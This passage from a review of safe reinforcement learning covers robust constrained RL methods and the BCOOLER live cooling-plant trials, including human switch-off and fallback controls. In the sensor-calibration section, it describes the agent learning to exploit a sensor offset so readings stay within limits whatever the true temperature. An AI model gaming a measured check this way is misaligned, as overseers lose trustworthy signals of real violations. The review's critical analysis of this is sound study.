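where $r_b$ is the task reward and $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied. As $\alpha$ increased, violations soon fell, but so did performance on the task. The formula makes it easy to see why. Cartpole has three constraints and a task reward of at most 1 per step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a cart that stands still with the pole hanging down satisfies all three and earns $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. A cart that balances the pole perfectly while breaking one limit earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ as well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues conclude that an agent should reason about constraints explicitly instead of having them mixed into its reward.

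Results for standard algorithms are more encouraging on a newer benchmark, *Gym4ReaL*. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) note that suites like the 2020 one add real-world difficulties to artificial tasks. Their benchmark models six applications: a dam, an elevator, a battery in a small power grid, a robot that picks up parts, currency trading and a town's water network. Standard algorithms beat simple rule-based controllers on most of them. Currency trading was an exception, and profits from the battery varied widely.

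Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A dam controller that acts once a day has time to correct a mistake, while a humanoid robot can fall if its corrections come slightly late. Some of the rule-based baselines were also weak. Those for the dam included releasing random amounts of water and always releasing the maximum. Gym4ReaL treats limits such as the reservoir's capacity as penalties in the reward, so its results don't establish how well an agent can respect a strict limit either. Salaorni and colleagues caution that success in their suite does not guarantee success on a real system.

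### Training against the worst case

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also changed physical properties of the simulated machines, such as the length of the pole, after training. In many cases the policy failed completely. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) had addressed this problem, called model misspecification, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They trained the agent against the worst of several versions of the system but did not include constraints.

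Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) added constraints in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, with Paduraru as the fourth of eight authors. They first confirmed that model misspecification affects constraints as well as returns. They trained agents on ten tasks until the agents stayed within their constraint limits on average, then altered the physics. As the alterations grew, returns fell and the agents exceeded their limits by more.

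Their main objective, which they call R3C (robust return, robust constraint), uses an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible system dynamics $p$:

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}^{p',\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \beta.$$

Here $\inf$ selects the dynamics with the lowest return and $\sup$ those with the highest cost. The policy must keep that highest cost within the limit $\beta$. A variant called RC (robust constraint) uses the worst case only for the cost and the nominal dynamics for the return. It suits systems where a change in the physics affects the constraint much more than the performance.

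The algorithm combines the two parts into one score, the worst-case return minus $\lambda$ times the worst-case cost. The number $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on cost, and the algorithm adjusts it during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{worst-case cost} - \beta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the limit is 0.1 and the estimated worst-case cost is 0.4, the price rises by $0.3\eta$. If the estimate is below the limit, the price falls. In reward shaping, by contrast, the researcher has to guess the right penalty in advance.

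During training the agent acts only in the nominal simulator, but at each step altered copies of the simulator calculate where the same action would have led from the same state. The experiments used an uncertainty set of three systems, the nominal one and two altered ones, so each step gave three possible next states. The agent's value networks learn from the worst of them.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and incurs no immediate cost, with a discount factor of 0.9 and $\lambda = 10$. The networks estimate future returns of 10, 8 and 5 from the three next states, and future costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with the nominal system first in each case. The R3C target is

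$$(1 + 0.9 \times 5) - 10 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 0.4) = 5.5 - 3.6 = 1.9.$$

An agent that considers only the nominal system would use a target of $(1 + 9) - 10 \times 0.09 = 9.1$, while the RC target is $10 - 3.6 = 6.4$.

A second action has the same reward, but its future return is 7 and its future cost is 0.15 in all three systems. Its target is $7.3 - 1.35 = 5.95$ under both R3C and nominal training. The nominal agent therefore prefers the first action, 9.1 to 5.95, while the R3C agent prefers the second, 5.95 to 1.9. Robust training favours actions whose results depend less on the details of the machine.

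In this example the third system is the worst for both return and cost, but the worst system for return can differ from the worst for cost. A heavier pole might reduce the return while a lighter one raises the cost. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs With Iteration Complexity Guarantees* points out that, because of this, the standard robust calculation can't be applied to a single combined value. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate return and cost separately, then combine the estimates. They prove that, for a fixed policy and a fixed $\lambda$, repeating the update makes both estimates converge. This does not guarantee that the final policy will meet its limit.

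### How well it worked

The authors tested the method on six combinations of task and physical change, using cartpole, the walker and the quadruped. They trained each agent on three values of a physical property and tested it on nine or ten others. The pole's mass, for example, was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 in training and ranged from 0.05 to 0.8 in testing. For the walker's torso length, every test value lay outside the training range.

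With D4PG as the base algorithm, R3C earned an average return of 734 and exceeded the cost limit by 0.10, while the non-robust version earned 673 and exceeded it by 0.18. The difference in return was smaller than the variation in the results, but the pattern was the same with DMPO, where the gap in return was larger, 752 against 599. With D4PG, using a worst-case estimate only for return barely reduced the overshoot, to 0.17, while using one only for cost reduced it to 0.11. The reduction in violations therefore came mainly from the worst-case estimate of cost.

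An average overshoot of 0.10 is still large. It is about the size of the limits for the cartpole (0.115) and walker (0.1) tasks, though the quadruped's limit was much looser, at 0.7. The measure counts any policy within its limit as 0, so good runs can't offset bad ones, and a positive average doesn't mean that every policy broke its limit. Even so, an operator could not rely on a robust policy to stay within its limit. The limit also applies to cumulative cost, and nothing prevents the agent from breaking it while learning, so the method doesn't replace a safety layer.

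When the walker's thigh length changed, by contrast, both R3C and RC kept costs far below the limit, which the authors take as a sign that the policies may be too cautious. One likely reason is that the theory allows the worst system to change at every step, as if a thigh could be long at one moment and short the next. Another is that the agent never runs in the altered simulators and only receives single next states from them, so it can't check its estimate of the worst-case cost against a complete run. In this test, $\lambda$ stayed above zero even though the agent was meeting its limit in the nominal system.

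A less cautious version takes the average return over the three systems but keeps the worst-case cost. Its target in the worked example would be about 4.3. It came close to R3C overall, with a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12, but did worse when the physical changes were large.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

All of this depends on which systems the researchers put in the uncertainty set. They chose them by hand, which they describe as common practice because engineers often know what is likely to vary. In the earlier paper, Mankowitz and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pendulum with arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres and tested it on arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Performance improved when they replaced the longest training arm with one closer to the test lengths. The method therefore gives little protection against kinds of wear that engineers fail to foresee, but including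 every conceivable fault may make the policy too cautious to be useful.

Later work has strengthened the theory. *Constrained reinforcement learning under model mismatch* presents an algorithm for large or continuous state spaces with guarantees on both worst-case reward and constraint violation at every training iteration, which the 2020 method lacks. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents a method that does not require strong duality, the condition that the penalized problem and the original constrained problem have the same best value. Without strong duality, adjusting a penalty weight such as $\lambda$ is not certain to lead to the best permitted policy. The 2025 paper still describes robust constrained learning as relatively underexplored.

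Even with better guarantees, the 2020 method has a practical obstacle, because it needs a simulator that can start from any state the agent reaches and calculate the next one under altered physics. That is easy for a simulated pole on a cart, but a real plant can't return to an earlier state and run again with a more worn pump. According to the 2019 workshop paper, good simulators of real systems are rare, and data-centre cooling plants are an example of systems too complex to model properly.

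## 2022 and after: live control of cooling plants

Without a good simulator of a cooling plant, a controller has to learn from the plant itself. Google and DeepMind had begun doing this in 2016, with a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. The operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. By 2018 the system was applying its settings directly, as Gamble and Gao explained in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picked the best combination that met its safety limits.

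Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's local controller then checked it again. If the system still broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state, and the operators could return to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. Because the baseline is historical, other changes at the data centres may explain part of the gain.

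The next step was to control plants that Google didn't own. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live trials at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. Jerry Luo and Paduraru share lead credit equally. Commercial buildings were harder to control than data centres because demand varies with the number of people inside and the agent had to coordinate several chillers.

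### What a chiller plant does

Many large buildings use chilled water for cooling. The water absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns to the chiller plant. A chiller there, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water called condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and cool the water passively.

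A rule-based controller, called the sequence of operations, normally runs the plant. It determines how many chillers, pumps and towers run and sets targets for them, called setpoints, such as a water temperature of 44°F. Simpler controllers then adjust the equipment to meet those targets. Engineers write the rules from experience and basic physics, but they can't write one for every combination of weather and demand. For example, making the condenser water colder uses more power in the towers but saves power in the chillers. The best balance changes with the load and the humidity, but the rule-based controller in one of the paper's comparisons kept the same condenser-water target throughout.

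The learning agent took over these decisions and left the simpler controllers in place. It chose 12 values every five minutes, some setpoints and some numbers of machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

### How BCOOLER chooses an action

The algorithm, BCOOLER, picks each action by search instead of having a network output it. Ten neural networks predict the consequences of possible actions. Each network takes in 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings, and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For each of 24 quantities that must stay within a limit, it also predicts the highest value in that time, or the lowest if the limit is a minimum.

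The networks retrain every day on the data collected so far. They learn to predict the result of taking an action and then continuing as the controller in the data did. Choosing the action with the best prediction should therefore improve slightly on that controller, and the next day's networks learn from the improved behaviour. This is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, applied to a working plant.

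The ten networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the standard deviation of the predictions, $\sigma$, is a rough measure of uncertainty.

At each decision, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the limits on the settings themselves. It favours settings close to the current ones and includes a few that are further away. It then drops every candidate that fails the test

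$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a limited quantity, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the safety margin. In the trials $\alpha$ was 1, a margin of one standard deviation. Of the candidates that remain, BCOOLER usually takes the one with the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\,\sigma_E$, the predicted energy use plus a similar penalty for uncertainty.

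Suppose the water temperature must stay at or below 44°F, and three candidates are available:

| Candidate | Predicted temperature | With margin | Predicted energy | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.2 ± 0.5 | 43.7 | 300 ± 10 | 310 |
| B | 43.5 ± 0.8 | 44.3 | 280 ± 10 | 290 |
| C | 42.8 ± 0.3 | 43.1 | 320 ± 5 | 325 |

B would use the least energy, and its predicted temperature is below the limit. But the networks' predictions for B vary so much that adding the margin raises the temperature to 44.3, which is above the limit, so BCOOLER rejects it. BCOOLER then chooses A over C because A's predicted energy use is lower, at 310 compared with 325.

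BCOOLER explores on 5% of decisions, or about 14 actions in a full day of control. When exploring, it counts uncertainty in an action's favour, which gives A an energy score of −290 and C a score of −315. It then chooses at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta \cdot \text{score}}$. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, it would pick A 56% of the time and C 44%. It would never pick B, because it explores only among actions that have passed the safety test.

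This is a practical form of safe exploration, but if B is safe, BCOOLER can learn this only indirectly, when data from similar actions brings the networks into agreement. The margin also measures only disagreement among the networks, so if all ten make the same mistake, $\sigma$ is small and the test offers little protection.

Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER can always keep its own settings within limits, because it checks them before acting, but can keep temperatures and flows within limits only if its predictions are right. The building managers would tolerate a small amount of violation, but the researchers found it very hard to get them to name a penalty for it. That ruled out the usual approach of subtracting a penalty from the reward.

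### The two trials

The first site was a university, where the plant cooled several buildings. The second was a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial ran for three months, between the hot and cold seasons. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller took alternate days, so that both would run under similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's actions might still affect the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each.

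BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use complex, going by the order in which the paper introduces them.

Alternating days make this better evidence than the before-and-after figure from Google's data centres. The baseline was also fair, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controllers while preparing the buildings for the trials. Luo and colleagues infer, probably rightly, that BCOOLER would save more in an average plant. But some of the extra saving would come from correcting bad rules, which an owner could do without a learning agent.

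The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, because there is less left to decide when the plant is working near its maximum. Averaging the percentages over time can therefore overstate the energy saved. For example, a plant might spend half its time at low load, using 100 kW, and half at high load, using 300 kW. If it saves 15% at low load and 5% at high load, the time-weighted average is 10%. But it saves 15 kW in each condition, or 30 out of 400, which is 7.5%. The paper breaks its savings down in percentages, and if it averaged those over time, the share of total energy saved may be somewhat below the headline figures of 9% and 13%.

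At one site, the savings also grew as the trial went on. The networks may have improved with more data, but the researchers were also fixing software during the trial, and the weather was getting cooler. The researchers don't claim to know which caused the increase.

The researchers ran no ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, because each variant would have needed its own long run through varied weather. So the trials support BCOOLER as a whole, including a good deal of engineering by hand, but can't show how much the uncertainty margin contributed.

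The paper gives a detailed record of the limits for one of the two sites. BCOOLER stayed within them most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The reported rates are averages, so they don't show how far a temperature went over its limit or for how long.

### Writing the limits down

The managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they found it much harder to list every problem in advance in a form that a program could use, which they had never needed to do before. After many discussions, the researchers, Trane and the managers arrived at 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the sensor readings. Some were simple, such as a maximum temperature, but one was a nested formula of minima and maxima over six other quantities, including values that a manager could change.

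Limits that made sense individually could conflict. At some steps BCOOLER produced no action because no candidate had passed every test. The researchers traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to decide which limits the plant needed.

They found other excessive limits by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The researchers and Trane then relaxed those limits. The plant had already run with these actions, which is some evidence that they were safe. However, this method finds only limits that are too strict. A missing limit may go unnoticed until the agent does something that a manager dislikes.

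The agent also couldn't predict far enough ahead for some decisions. To avoid wear, a chiller was not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the agent would have to predict whether the others could cope for the next two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run, which was important to the plant's safe operation, and left the remaining settings to the networks. They gave up on having the agent choose the order in which the chillers start, because that decision changes only every few weeks.

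The sensors drifted out of calibration, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. BCOOLER learned to work around one such error. The main supply sensor's reading could not exceed 45°F, but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so BCOOLER learned that it could set that chiller to 47°F and the main sensor would still read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because it saves energy. It also shows that the agent keeps the reading within its limit, whatever the true temperature is. If the main sensor were the faulty one, the same behaviour would make the water too warm, and the data would not show the violation.

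### Models that ignored the action

The most serious modelling problem came from the historical data. The rule-based controller was deterministic and kept many settings constant, so its logs lacked the variety that off-policy evaluation needs. Networks trained on these logs predicted energy use with low average error from the weather and the load alone, and their predictions often did not depend on the action at all. This made them useless for control, since the search depends on predicting how the effects of different actions differ.

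To detect this, the researchers borrowed unit tests from software engineering. They collected a few dozen relationships that the networks should have learned, each supported by expert knowledge and the plant's data. For instance, running two chillers takes more power than running one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. A test would start from a recorded moment with two chillers, change the number to one, hold everything else fixed and check whether the predicted energy use changed by the right amount. With early networks, the prediction didn't change at all.

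The main remedy was to remove inputs. The researchers kept 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and gave each group of predictions only the relevant inputs, so a network predicting water flow received the pump settings and little else. They accepted a sometimes higher ordinary prediction error to get networks that responded properly to actions. The networks still missed some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps. One solution was to train only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, discarding about ten times as much data from the old controller. BCOOLER's data was more useful because it was more varied, even though the plant produced fewer than 300 new records a day.

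The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The check is sensible but covers only relationships that someone thought to test, so a model could pass every test and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings.

### Returning control

The rule-based controller remained the default throughout. BCOOLER could only send recommendations, and the plant did not use them until an operator flipped a switch. The building's management system then ran its own safety checks on each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

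Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind and Trane could each switch BCOOLER off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After such a shutdown, Trane had to switch it back on by hand. Requiring a person's agreement before the agent can resume addresses part of the earlier worry that an agent might come to rely on its backup.

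Luo and colleagues mention that takeovers happened and that some exposed faulty sensor data, but they don't report how many takeovers there were. That number would help separate the agent's own reliability from the protection the building's systems gave it.

### Later deployments

The 2026 survey describes BCOOLER as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". It still counts BCOOLER among the better-documented cases, because the BCOOLER paper explains what the agent controlled, what happened when it failed and how the researchers measured the result. The survey finds that improvements over established systems are typically about one or two percent across the industries it covers, so BCOOLER's 9% and 13% are large by comparison.

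The survey classifies BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but does not classify Google's data-centre system that way, because no public primary source confirms that it is. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does call the data-centre system reinforcement learning. The disagreement matters little in practice here, since Luo and colleagues describe the core of BCOOLER as similar to the data-centre algorithm.

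Other groups have put learning controllers into real buildings. The 2024 review mentions a system that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS developed with the Vector Institute for its network sites, where cooling equipment uses about 40% of the energy. It also describes agents that took control of heating and cooling in a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe in 2020. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) deployed both methods in housing. Because these systems and settings differ from BCOOLER's, they support the general approach more than BCOOLER's particular figures.

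The system most similar in approach is the one in *From Data to Valves* (2026), which controls the chilled-water valves of individual cooling units in hot climates. It too learns from the building's own data without a simulator, makes a decision every five minutes and acts only within fixed safety limits. It retrains every night on a device inside the building. *From Data to Valves* says that real deployments of reinforcement learning in this field are still few, after a decade of results in simulation.

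Much of the research still relies on models. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) studied a plant that serves nine buildings at an Australian university and is much like BCOOLER's first site. They fitted models of the chillers and cooling demand to historical data, then trained an agent on those models with the constraints built into its reward. This avoids experiments on a live plant but makes the method dependent on the fitted models.

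Researchers also disagree about how much control to hand over to reinforcement learning. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that replace a building's basic controllers from agents that tune those controllers, choose their setpoints (as BCOOLER does) or work alongside model-based control. They object to treating reinforcement learning as the natural successor to conventional control, and want designers to justify its role in each system. BCOOLER fits that advice well because it needed the conventional controllers to carry out its decisions and to take over when it failed.

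### Paduraru's later papers

Luo and colleagues ended by discussing the difficulty of scaling up, since each new building had required a great deal of engineering. They suggested, among other things, training an agent on simulations of many kinds of plant and transferring what it learns to real ones. dblp lists two more cooling papers from 2022 that Paduraru co-wrote, one on a partly physics-based model of an industrial cooling system and the other on splitting the control problem into levels.

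After that, his listed papers are no longer about buildings. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) again concerns a physical machine, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnets, and its authors include the team behind the Swiss tokamak TCV. Besides the sorting paper, the others from 2023 are about memory allocation and neural networks for graphs. The language-model paper, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, came out in 2024. No title after 2022 mentions constraints or safe exploration.
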